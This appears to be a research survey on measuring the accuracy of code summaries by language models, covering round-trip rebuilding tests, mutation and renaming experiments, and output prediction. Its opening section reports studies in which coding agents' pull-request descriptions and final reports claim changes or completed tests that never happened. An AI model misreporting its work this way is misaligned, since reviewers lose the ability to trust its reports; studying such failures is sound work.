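Both kinds of fault occur when coding agents describe their own work. An agent usually submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to a project, with a description for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and changes in 406 of them, or 1.7%.

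That figure doesn't cover every false statement. Gong and colleagues used a simple score that checks three things: whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and whether its language fits the type of task. None of these checks would detect "largest" written in place of "smallest". The score found only 55% of even the clear mismatches that people had identified in a sample of 600.

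The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were placeholders or generic text. Some of the false claims probably described plans that the agent never carried out, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers accepted only 28% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80% of the rest. They may have rejected many of the mismatched ones because the work was unfinished, regardless of the description.

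Comparisons with human developers give mixed results. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) used pull requests from the same collection, which dates from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents' messages about single commits matched the code slightly better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The second score did not involve the code, so a false claim that appeared in both the description and the commit messages would have raised it.

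*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable to agents. It used CodeBERT, a network trained on code and text, to measure how similar descriptions were to the code changes. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. But even the worst-matched description by an agent scored 0.72, so the measure hardly separates good descriptions from bad ones.

Researchers find more errors when they read more closely. For *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), annotators checked commit messages written by three fairly small models and found false or otherwise faulty content in 14% to 22% of them. The best single automatic score was only slightly better than chance at detecting these messages, though combining several scores helped. Current agents use much stronger models, so their error rate may be lower, but the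 gap between 1.7% and these figures also reflects how closely the researchers checked.

Some claims can't be checked against the code. When an agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed, only a record of its actions can show whether it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) categorizes 339 inaccurate claims from agents' reports. Of these, 69% overstated how much of the task the agent had achieved, though the agent had sometimes done real work. Because the percentage covers only inaccurate claims, it doesn't measure how common such claims are.

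*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares each final report with a log of what the agent did. Nine reports conflicted with the log. All nine described the work as complete, and none were among the 21 that acknowledged failure or only partial success. One report, by GPT-5.6 Sol, stated that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run.

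## Rebuilding the program from its description

A round-trip test can detect omissions as well as false statements in a code summary. One model summarizes some code, and another, given only the summary, writes a new program from it. The new program is then run against the original program's unit tests, and it should fail if the summary is false or omits something the tests check.

OpenAI's researchers graded Codex-era docstrings by hand, by nearly the same standard. Rebuilding the program from its summary automates this check, but the result then depends on the rebuilding model as well as the summary.

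### The test applied to `get_min`

Suppose `get_min` has two tests. After a program adds 3, 1 and 2 to the heap, the method must return 1, and with an empty heap it must return `None`. The rebuilding model also gets the method's name and inputs, because the tests couldn't call the new method otherwise. It might produce the following:

| Summary | Possible new code | Items 3, 1, 2 | Empty heap |
|---|---|---|---|
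| "Return the largest element, or None if the heap is empty." | `return max(self.heap) if self.heap else None` | Fails | Passes |
| "Gives back the minimum item and yields nothing when no items are stored." | `return min(self.heap) if self.heap else None` | Passes | Passes |
| "Return the smallest element." | `return min(self.heap)` | Passes | Fails |
| "Return the smallest element." | `return min(self.heap) if self.heap else None` | Passes | Passes |

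The wrong summary fails and the paraphrase passes, although BLEU scored the wrong summary higher. The vague summary appears twice because its result depends on what the model guesses should happen with an empty list. Python's `min` raises an error in that case, but a careful model may handle it without instructions and happen to choose `None`.

Even the wrong summary could pass if the only test used a heap with one item, because the largest element would also be the smallest. The model rebuilding the code might also write a method that returns the smallest element because the method is named `get_min`, despite the word "largest" in the summary.

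### How pass@1 works

The usual score for rebuilt programs is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes every test, averaged over all problems. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for each problem, count the number c that pass, and average c/n. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the standard estimate for one problem as

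pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 5 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.25 but pass@10 is 0.98. A large k makes sense for a programmer who can try several programs and keep one that works. It would be too generous to a summary, since a vague one would succeed whenever any of ten guesses was right.

### HumanEvalExplain

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known round-trip benchmark, HumanEvalExplain, as part of HumanEvalPack. The benchmark uses the HumanEval problems in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. The model is given a correct solution without its docstring and has to explain it, then write the function again from its own explanation.

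A model could cheat by putting the code in the explanation, so a program deletes any passage of at least 20 characters that also occurs in the solution. Shorter lines, such as the 19-character `return self.heap[0]`, can escape this rule. The explanation also can't be longer than the original docstring. The prompt states the limit, but the models of the time were bad at counting characters. Some wrote far too little, and others wrote too much and had their explanations cut off.

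These are some of the original pass@1 scores, as percentages averaged over the six languages. The last column is for HumanEvalPack's ordinary programming task, in which models write each function from the original docstring.

| Model | From its own explanation | From the original docstring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.1 | 78.3 |
| WizardCoder | 27.5 | 40.1 |
| OctoCoder | 24.5 | 35.5 |
| BLOOMZ | 7.5 | 11.5 |
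| StarCoder | 0.0 | 27.6 |

StarCoder scored zero because it wrote code when asked for an explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues disqualified any model that did this in all of the first ten cases they inspected, so the score doesn't mean that all of StarCoder's explanations were false.

The newest public score seems to be 57.16, which NVIDIA lists for Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, a small model that IBM (2024) released in October 2024. The model's Hugging Face card gives the same figure, along with 64.63 for the ordinary programming task. If 57.16 is an average over six languages, Granite did better than GPT-4 had. If it covers only Python, Granite did worse than GPT-4, which scored 64.6. Either way, the figure is two years old, so we can't use it to judge how well today's leading models would do.

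### Round-trip correctness

HumanEvalExplain needs problems that somebody has written and tested for the purpose. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted a test that would work on any code with unit tests. Their score for a piece of code is

RTC = (1/(D × P)) × Σ s

where D is the number of descriptions the model writes, P is the number of programs it writes from each description, and s is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. They used three descriptions of up to 128 characters each and one program per description.

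One example comes from the Python library more-itertools. The code keeps a window of recent items, and once the window is full, it lowers the count of the oldest item. Of three descriptions, one explained the counting but left out the condition that the window must be full, one included the condition, and one was wrong. Only the program built from the description with the condition passed, so the score was 1/3.

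Sometimes the missing code is obvious from its surroundings and the model needs no description. To allow for this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and ran the test again. They call the difference between the two scores the lift:

lift = RTC − score without a description

The table shows their results, in percent, on the Python problems in HumanEval. The no-description column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

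| Model | From the original docstring | Round trip | No description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Without a description, the two Gemini models did equally well. When each was given its own descriptions, Gemini Nano 2 gained 3.7 points and Gemini 1 Pro gained 19.6. Pro may have written better descriptions or followed them better, and we can't tell which from the gains alone.

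Across seven models, round-trip scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with ordinary pass@1 on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a benchmark for data analysis. The Spearman correlations were 0.90 on HumanEval and 0.81 on ARCADE. Allamanis and colleagues take this as evidence that the round trip is a valid measure of a model's coding ability. It is much weaker evidence that the round trip measures the quality of descriptions, because both benchmarks test how well a model writes code from text. That task is also half of the round trip, and this overlap alone could explain the high correlations.

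### Scoring single summaries

*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses the round trip to score individual summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash rebuilds every function, whichever model wrote the summary. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs, then tests the original and rebuilt functions. The correctness score is the share of inputs for which the outputs match. If three of ten test heaps for `get_min` were empty or held a single item, the wrong summary would get 0.3.

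To validate the score, the two researchers separately chose the more correct summary in each of 100 pairs and kept the 84 pairs on which they agreed. SONAR gave the higher score to the summary they preferred in 96% of these pairs. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the summaries directly, they did so in 60% and 51%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two models, because a tie counted as a miss and they are probably more likely than SONAR to give two summaries the same score. Dropping the pairs on which the researchers disagreed also made the test easier for every method.

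Summaries with higher correctness scores were also more useful to other models. The correctness score had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with whether a model could write a working, faster version of the function from its summary, and 0.41 with whether it could write a working Java version. On the first task, the highest correlation for any similarity score was only 0.15. But both tasks, like the round trip, involve writing code from the summary, so they partly test the same thing.

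### What can distort the result

A strong rebuilding model can fill gaps in a poor description. The main control for this is the lift, which removes credit for whatever the model could have written without the description. On HumanEval, the function's name often reveals the task, as with `is_palindrome`. Replacing such names with neutral ones would make the model depend more on the description. But the lift doesn't remove every lucky guess. A model that writes nothing useful from "TODO: Implement." might still handle the empty heap correctly once it reads "Return the smallest element."

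Comparing several rebuilding models helps show how much the choice of model affects the score. When Dristi and Dwyer replaced Gemini with Qwen2.5-Coder or OLMo, correctness scores changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the Spearman correlation with the original scores was 0.88 to 0.89. The score is fairly stable among capable models, though all three could fill in details missing from a description in the same way.

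A weak rebuilding model has the opposite effect, because its programs can fail even when the description is good. OctoCoder solved only 35.5% of the problems when given the original docstrings, so its score of 24.5% on HumanEvalExplain doesn't mean that three-quarters of its explanations were bad. Giving the rebuilding model a description known to be good shows roughly how high a score it could reach. HumanEval's docstrings set a demanding standard because they include example inputs and outputs.

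When comparing how well models describe code, it is also better to use the same model to rebuild the programs from all the descriptions, as SONAR does. Allamanis and colleagues had each model rebuild from its own descriptions, because one model's phrasing might confuse another. That makes sense for finding good all-round coding models, but a model that describes code well and programs badly will get a low score.

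The round trip also rewards narration, which is describing the code line by line. "If `self.heap` is empty, return None; otherwise return the item at index 0" would pass both tests of `get_min` without mentioning the smallest element. The rebuilding model is less likely to go wrong with this description than with the paraphrase, but a person would learn almost nothing from it that isn't already clear from the code. Length limits and the 20-character rule discourage narration, though neither would rule out this example.

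SONAR measures the problem with a separate abstraction score. Three models each write three programs from the summary and are told to follow any implementation details it contains. The score is 1 minus the average similarity of the nine programs in structure and wording. The programs are more alike when the summary narrates the code than when it describes the purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries averaged 0.88 for correctness, but they often listed the steps of the code and reused its names. Asking models for abstract summaries, or showing them examples, raised abstraction by up to 10 percentage points and left correctness about the same. A high abstraction score is not useful on its own, because a summary too vague to follow would also produce nine different programs.

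The model that rebuilds the program may have memorised well-known problems. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a few words may be enough for a model to recall a solution. Allamanis and colleagues found very high scores for TheAlgorithms, a collection of textbook algorithms, and the lowest scores for jedi, a library that analyses Python code. Textbook algorithms are also easier to describe, so memory may explain only part of the gap. Testing a model without the description reveals solutions it can recall from the function's name, but not those prompted by the description itself, such as the standard code for "merge sort". Using recent or private code is a better safeguard against memorisation.

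Even a fair rebuilding is only as informative as the tests used to check it. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, according to *AdaCoder* (2025). HumanEval+, an extended version, adds about 764 more per problem. Where no tests exist, SONAR uses a fuzzer instead. In their experiments on real projects, Allamanis and colleagues first deleted each piece of code and ran the tests without it. They excluded about 40% of the pieces because all the tests still passed.

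More output tests won't reveal everything a reader may want to know. The original `get_min` reads one position in a list, while the version rebuilt with `min` searches the whole list. Both return the same value, but the rebuilt one is much slower on a large heap. Small changes in behaviour are also hard to study by rebuilding the program. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) rejected the method for that purpose in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* because errors in rebuilding could hide whether a summary had captured the change.

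### Grading students' explanations

Programming teachers use "Explain in Plain English" questions, in which students read code and describe its purpose, but the answers take a long time to grade. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, had GPT-4 write a function from each answer and gave full marks if the function passed the teacher's tests. A teacher can then add a question by supplying only code and tests, and a student who gets it wrong can see the generated function and the test it failed.

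They tried the method on 6,380 old exam answers to 42 questions from an introductory Python course. They measured its agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which compares two graders and, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 with a single generated function. Generating five functions made almost no difference, whether a majority had to pass (0.58) or only one (0.57).

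In most of the disagreements, the tests accepted an answer that the human graders rejected. The graders required an answer to be correct, unambiguous and high-level. For a function that returns `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, they rejected "the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list" because the student hadn't said that this is the average. GPT-4 turned the same answer into correct code. On some longer functions that follow a pattern taught in the course, such as adding up the positive numbers in a list, kappa was above 0.8.

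In a smaller group of errors, the method marked correct answers wrong. One answer correctly described a function as returning the part of a string between `y` and `z`, which were the names of its inputs. Because GPT-4 hadn't seen the original code, it wrote a function that looked for the letters "y" and "z". Telling students not to use variable names, or telling GPT-4 what the inputs are, would avoid this.

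*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) notes that grading a description by rebuilding the program from it can't distinguish surface-level answers from those that show a deeper understanding. A teacher who accepts any correct description may not mind this leniency, but it matters more if the aim is to find out whether students see the purpose of the code.

### Code from real projects

Round trips are harder to run on most code in public repositories than on exam questions. A function taken out of its project usually lacks the classes, libraries or data it needs to run, and many functions have no tests. A fuzzer can make up for missing tests but can't supply a database the function depends on. Dristi and Dwyer found that almost every widely used summarisation dataset consists of code that can't be executed, so they took most of their 500 functions from code-generation benchmarks.

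One solution is to keep the function in its original project. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 Python projects with working tests, removed short passages of code and had models rebuild them in place. The final set had 5,961 passages from 58 projects. The average lift was 21.5 points for Gemini 1 Pro and 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2, higher than on HumanEval, perhaps because models could guess less of the code from a function's name.

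*Remember Your Trace* (2026) applies the same idea to documentation for whole repositories. The researchers removed the bodies of 312 functions in 20 projects, had a model rewrite them from the documentation, and ran 564 test cases. They gave the model the function's documentation alone, with the module's, or with both the module's and the repository's, so comparing the results can show whether each level helps.

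*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) uses the round trip to improve docstrings. Its system, Documentary, has a model rebuild a function from its docstring and the rest of the file, list the differences from the original, and revise the docstring, for up to five rounds. One four-line method in the paper has only the docstring "Soft breaks". The rebuilt version prints a line break immediately, while the original changes settings that other methods read later.

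Documentary uses an LLM judge to compare the two versions because running arbitrary code isn't always possible. When the researchers ran tests instead, they found that the system had produced a sufficient docstring for 53.4% of the functions. The judge makes the method usable on more code but brings back the risk that a model will overlook a small difference.

Some researchers now rebuild entire libraries. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares ways to represent a repository and, as a control, rebuilds six projects from their official documentation. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) uses a model to check that generated documentation has enough information to rebuild a project's features, but not so much detail that the task becomes trivial.

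In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested what documents describing a program contribute to rebuilding it. For each of 29 Python libraries, a language model wrote three documents, covering purpose, requirements and architecture, based on a map of the library's dependencies and a few project files. A coding agent then rebuilt each library from either the statement of purpose alone or all three documents. In both cases, the agent also had a specification of the library's interface and some of the tests.

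The extra documents made no significant difference to the share of hidden tests that the new libraries passed, which was 33.7% in one case and 35.8% in the other. But they made the libraries' division into modules closer to the original, raising an F1 score for the match from 0.54 to 0.63. A maintainer who needs to know where a feature belongs would value this information about modules, but someone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the documents added almost nothing.

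## What good scores show about understanding code

A model can describe ordinary code accurately without working out its behaviour, so good scores may not show that it understands the code. This applies even when developers rate its summaries highly, the summaries contain no false statements, and another model can rebuild the program from them.

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, call a property like understanding a construct, meaning that researchers can't measure it directly and have to infer it from scores. To support that inference, the scores should cover the different aspects of the property and agree with other measures of it. Most of the coding-agent benchmarks they examined measured a broad ability such as "software engineering capability" only by the share of tasks passed. An average rating for summaries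 is just as narrow a basis for a claim about understanding.

A good summary of `get_min` has at least three possible explanations other than understanding the code. The words "get", "min" and "heap" are enough to produce "Returns the smallest element in the heap". Most algorithms textbooks cover heaps, so a model that identifies one can describe the textbook version. If the class comes from a popular library, the model may reproduce its published documentation from training data, just as it may reproduce the reference comments in public datasets.

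All three usually give the right answer, because most names are accurate and most heaps work in the usual way. They make different predictions once somebody changes the code:

| What the description relies on | Behaviour changes, names stay | Names change, behaviour stays | Documentation disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and comments | Stays the same and is now false | Becomes vague, or false if the new names mislead | Gets worse if it relied on comments |
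| A familiar algorithm | Stays the same and is now false | Stays true | Stays the same |
| Remembered documentation | Stays the same and is now false | Gets worse if the names prompted the memory | Stays the same |
| The code's behaviour | Changes to match | Stays true, but may lose the purpose | Stays true, but may lose the purpose |

A model can use all of these at once, so no single test will show which one it relies on. Using names isn't a fault in itself, since a programmer who saw only `get_min` would also have to trust the name. The informative cases are those where the name conflicts with the visible code.

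### Changing what the code does

Khatib and colleagues created such cases with mutations. Their test has four steps:

1. Ask the model to explain a program in plain English.
2. Make a small edit that changes what the program does.
3. Ask for an explanation of the edited program in a fresh session, so that the model has no access to its first answer.
4. Have a person compare the two explanations and decide whether they reveal the edit.

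One of the edits was to `get_min`:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]   # was self.heap[0]
```

The original method returns the first item in the heap's list, and the edited one returns the last, because position −1 in Python is the end of a list. If a program adds 3, 1 and 2 to the heap, the list becomes 1, 3, 2, so the original method returns 1 and the edited one returns 2. GPT-4 described both as returning the smallest element in the heap. It had received the whole program, including the methods that order the items. Without those methods, its description of the edited version could have been right, because a class might keep its smallest item last.

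The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 had largely written itself, and 324 edits. Two of the researchers judged every pair of explanations and agreed on 96.6% of them.

| Type of program | Edits that GPT-4's explanations reflected |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multiple threads | 17.3% |

Neither the position nor the type of the edit made a significant difference to whether the explanation reflected it, but the length of the program mattered. The median program was 60 lines long when the explanation reflected the edit and 116 lines when it didn't.

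The second experiment used 50 programs that people had written for a set of Python problems designed not to overlap with models' training data. Each program got three edits, and the researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the same ones:

| Type of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Operator or condition changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
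| Value changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 did much worse here than on the single functions in the first experiment, although most of these programs are single functions too. The problems may be harder, or GPT-4 may have found its own code easier to explain. One person judged all 150 edits for both models, so any leniency or strictness would have affected both scores about equally. The improvement is large, but the researchers tested GPT-5.2 only on short programs, not on the larger ones where GPT-4 had done worst.

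### Too little detail, or the wrong program

An explanation can fail this test by describing the program that somebody meant to write instead of the one in the prompt, as GPT-4 did with `get_min`. When the researchers removed the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, a standard sorting method, GPT-4 still described the code as incrementing the index. This fits the idea that it was describing a familiar algorithm. Another program had a function that printed each customer's wallet balance after the label "Wallet: ". The edited version printed the contents of the shopping cart but kept the label, and GPT-4 still described it as printing wallet balances, which suggests that it relied on the words in the code.

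The explanation can also be too general to reveal the edit. One program contained a function that finds the representative member, or root, of a set. The edit changed `return i` to a bare `return`, so the function returned nothing. Both explanations said that an item is the root if it is its own parent, but neither said what the function returns in that case.

A model that leaves out a detail like this may still have understood it. Nobody explaining a 116-line program in plain English would mention every line, so the fall from 76.5% to 17.3% may partly reflect that explanations of larger programs leave out more. A follow-up question would help to check this, because a model that can say what the function returns when asked directly had only left the detail out. Omissions can be hard to distinguish from errors, though. For example, "finds the root" is arguably false of a function that returns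 nothing.

The test can also score a model too highly. In one edit to merge sort, the condition `len(arr) > 1` became `len(arr) > 2`. GPT-4's new explanation included the check for a length greater than 2, which counted as a success. But a model can repeat the changed number without inferring that the function no longer sorts a list of two items. Like the round-trip test, this test rewards narrating the code line by line.

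In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2 noticed the edit, it also called the code incorrect or warned that it would crash. That requires some comparison between what the code does and what it was probably meant to do. Khatib and colleagues suggest a less demanding explanation, that the model notices a departure from a standard pattern without working out its effects. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gives this some support with other models. When Claude 4.5 correctly judged a HumanEval program to be faulty, its explanation described the right symptom 97.5% of the time but the right type of bug only 65.0% of the time.

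Relying only on what the code does can also be a mistake. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a model that received a faulty program, assumed the fault was intended and wrote a test requiring the wrong result. A maintainer reading about the edited `get_min` needs to know both that it returns the last item in the list and that its name suggests it should return the smallest.

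### Changing the names

The opposite experiment keeps the code's behaviour and changes the names. In an early example, *Understanding Code Semantics* (Mondal, Lodha and colleagues, 2023) replaced function and variable names with generic ones such as `func1` and `arg1`. On Python, the BLEU score of CodeT5, a small model trained on code, fell from 20.0 to 12.8. Training the same model on renamed code raised its score on the renamed test set to 16.5. About half of the loss therefore came from how the model had learned to use names, since the renamed code still contained enough information to recover that much.

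The rest is harder to interpret because developers tend to use the same words in their comments as in the names in their code. BLEU would therefore also penalise a correct summary that lacked those words.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. When GPT-4o summarised a class that implements the game Minesweeper, it recognised the game and explained how a player wins, but with the names removed it described updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Across a set of such classes, removing the names lowered the average score for GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points.

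Scores for summaries of programming contest solutions changed much less. Three models lost between 3 and 6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. Contest programmers mostly use one- or two-letter names, so there was little to remove, and the algorithm usually reveals the purpose. This result counts against the idea that models only read names, but it can't show whether a model worked out what the code does or recognised a well-known algorithm.

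The large drop for ordinary classes does not show that the models misread the code either. The judge compared each summary with a reference that stated the code's purpose, so an accurate description of what the code does to the grid would lose marks for not mentioning Minesweeper. Removing names also removes information, some of which may not appear anywhere else in the code.

Misleading names make a better test, because the code still contains the evidence for the right answer. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) put names from one function into an unrelated one. They showed a model the altered code and asked it to choose between a description of what the code does and a description of the function the names came from. The table shows how often the model chose correctly.

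| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

With neutral names, the last three models did almost as well as before, so they could match code to a description without the original names. The names of functions defined elsewhere stayed in place, though, and may have helped. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases, which shows that names could outweigh the other evidence in the code.

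Warning the models that names might be wrong, or showing them examples, improved their summaries of misleadingly named code but didn't close the gap. Misleading names had much less effect when the answer followed directly from nearby lines. Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a variable, such as a list or a number, in code that made the type clear. Giving that variable a misleading name changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and none of the differences from the original names was significant.

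They also shuffled all the tokens of each function into random order and asked GPT-3.5-turbo to summarise the result. The ROUGE-L score was 15.0, the same as for code in the right order with neutral names, compared with 18.8 for the original code. Since a model can get a score of 15.0 without any program to read, such a score is very weak evidence that it understands programs.

All of these models are at least a generation old. In a case study of two programs, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode misleading names in readable code but, in other settings, kept wrong names next to comments that described the code correctly.

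People also fall for misleading names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short functions. The students' accuracy was 40.5% with the original names, 38.7% with uninformative ones and 38.0% with misleading ones. The best model scored 63.8%, 64.2% and 51.8%. It beat the students in all three cases, but misleading names lowered its accuracy far more. The least experienced students dropped from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced rose from 40% to 56%, although the 56% seems to come from only 27 answers. If being misled by a name meant that a model didn't understand code, it would mean the same for many beginners.

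### Reading the code or remembering the documentation

Neither kind of edit directly shows how much a model remembers about a project. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model got only the question. In the code-only condition, it could also search and read the project's files, with every docstring, comment and documentation file removed. In the documented condition, it could search and read the files with nothing removed.

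The questions concern ten well-known Python projects, such as the web framework Django, and ask what a component is, why it works as it does, where something happens or how. Claude Opus 4.6 explored the code, wrote a model answer and then derived a question from it. For 528 questions, an automatic check removed anything from the answer that a reader could learn only from the documentation. GPT-5.4 then marked each response from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the final score is

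score = (accuracy + completeness + specificity)/15

| Model | Closed-book | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Access to the code raised the average score by 0.36. Adding the documentation raised it by almost nothing, partly because the researchers had removed the claims that needed documentation. On another 100 questions designed to depend on documentation, the average was 0.629 without the code, 0.860 with the code, and 0.931 with both, so the documentation added 0.07.

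Models can score 0.5 closed-book without remembering half of the answers, because a third of the marks are for specificity. A response can earn those marks by naming files and functions, even if it is wrong about them. On the 100 documentation questions, Claude's closed-book responses averaged 4.05 for specificity but 3.05 for accuracy.

In the code-only condition, a model could still recognise a stripped file and recall the missing docstring. But DeepSeek, which had the lowest closed-book score, matched Claude, which had the highest, once both could read the code. If the models had relied mostly on memory, DeepSeek should have stayed behind. This is good evidence that such models don't merely repeat documentation, at least when they answer detailed questions about a project they can search.

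The test shows little about the effect of names, because the researchers left them in place. They point out that a name like `validate_email_format` reveals most of a function's purpose, and they suggest repeating the test with meaningless names. They also relied on a single judge and haven't yet compared its scores with people's.

### Predicting what a program does

If understanding is a single ability, a model that describes code well should also do well on other tasks that need it. The most common of these tasks is output prediction, in which a model is given a program and an input and must state the result without running the code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses output prediction as a stand-in for understanding and finds that even some leading models become unreliable when the inputs change.

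Le, Pham and colleagues tested the same four models on summarizing code and predicting its output. The table shows the models' average marks for summaries of whole classes and the percentage of outputs they predicted correctly on a harder selection from the same benchmark.

| Model | Summaries | Summaries, names removed | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 76.6 |
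| Qwen3-Coder | 87.2 | 72.1 | 92.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 81.1 |

With the original names, the four models' summary scores were within 1.5 points of one another, while their output prediction scores differed by up to 16 points. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0. Without the original names, the summary scores spread out, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both tasks, and the correlation rose to 0.8. Four models are far too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if good names let weaker models write summaries as good as those of stronger ones.

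High marks for summaries are now so common that they do little to distinguish models. In *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of many coding abilities, GPT-4o gave GPT-5's summaries 98.4%, and even Llama 3.3 70B got 96.0%. Models trained to reason step by step had no consistent advantage. The human baseline scored 44.6%. The marks evidently measure how well the text suits the judge. If they measured understanding, the people behind the human baseline would understand code less than half as well as Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model from 2024.

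Reasoning helps much more with output prediction. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models did far better with reasoning switched on. The best setting correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones, but less than 66% of intermediate program states. Complexity also lowers accuracy, as it did for explanations in the mutation experiment. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was worse at predicting inputs from outputs when programs scored higher on any of nine complexity measures.

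A model can describe a function well and still fail to trace its execution. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a person may know that a function sorts a list and still make a mistake when sorting fifty numbers by hand. Predicting a program's output requires patience and accuracy as well as understanding, and it doesn't test knowledge of what the program is for.

A model may also make a correct prediction without tracing the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a method named `binomialCoefficient`. The model calculated the answer from the mathematical formula that the name refers to, largely ignoring the code. It would probably have given the same answer if the code had contained a bug.

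A program's output doesn't depend on its variable names, but when Le, Pham and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, models predicted the output less accurately in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. To find out why, they gave the models new inputs for the contest programs and counted how often a model answered with the published output for the old input. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, five times with names that were hard to tell apart and twice with misleading ones. The original names apparently helped it recall a stored answer. DeepSeek V3 never did this on the contest programs.

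Two other signs of understanding also have weaknesses. One is the ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 models of the time struggled with this, as GPT-4-turbo did in the study by Crupi and colleagues. The other is consistency. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) proposes that a model that understands a program should describe it the same way every time, but acknowledges that the descriptions can all share the same error. Checking whether different models agree has the same weakness.

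### Is correct behaviour enough?

On one view, understanding code consists only of being able to describe it reliably, with descriptions that reflect every change in behaviour, stay correct under any change of names and are accurate for projects the model has never encountered. We judge people the same way. A teacher grades a student's explanation from the answer and perhaps a follow-up question, without inspecting the student's brain. This view also allows for degrees of understanding, so we can say that GPT-5.2 understands short functions better than GPT-4 does and cite the evidence.

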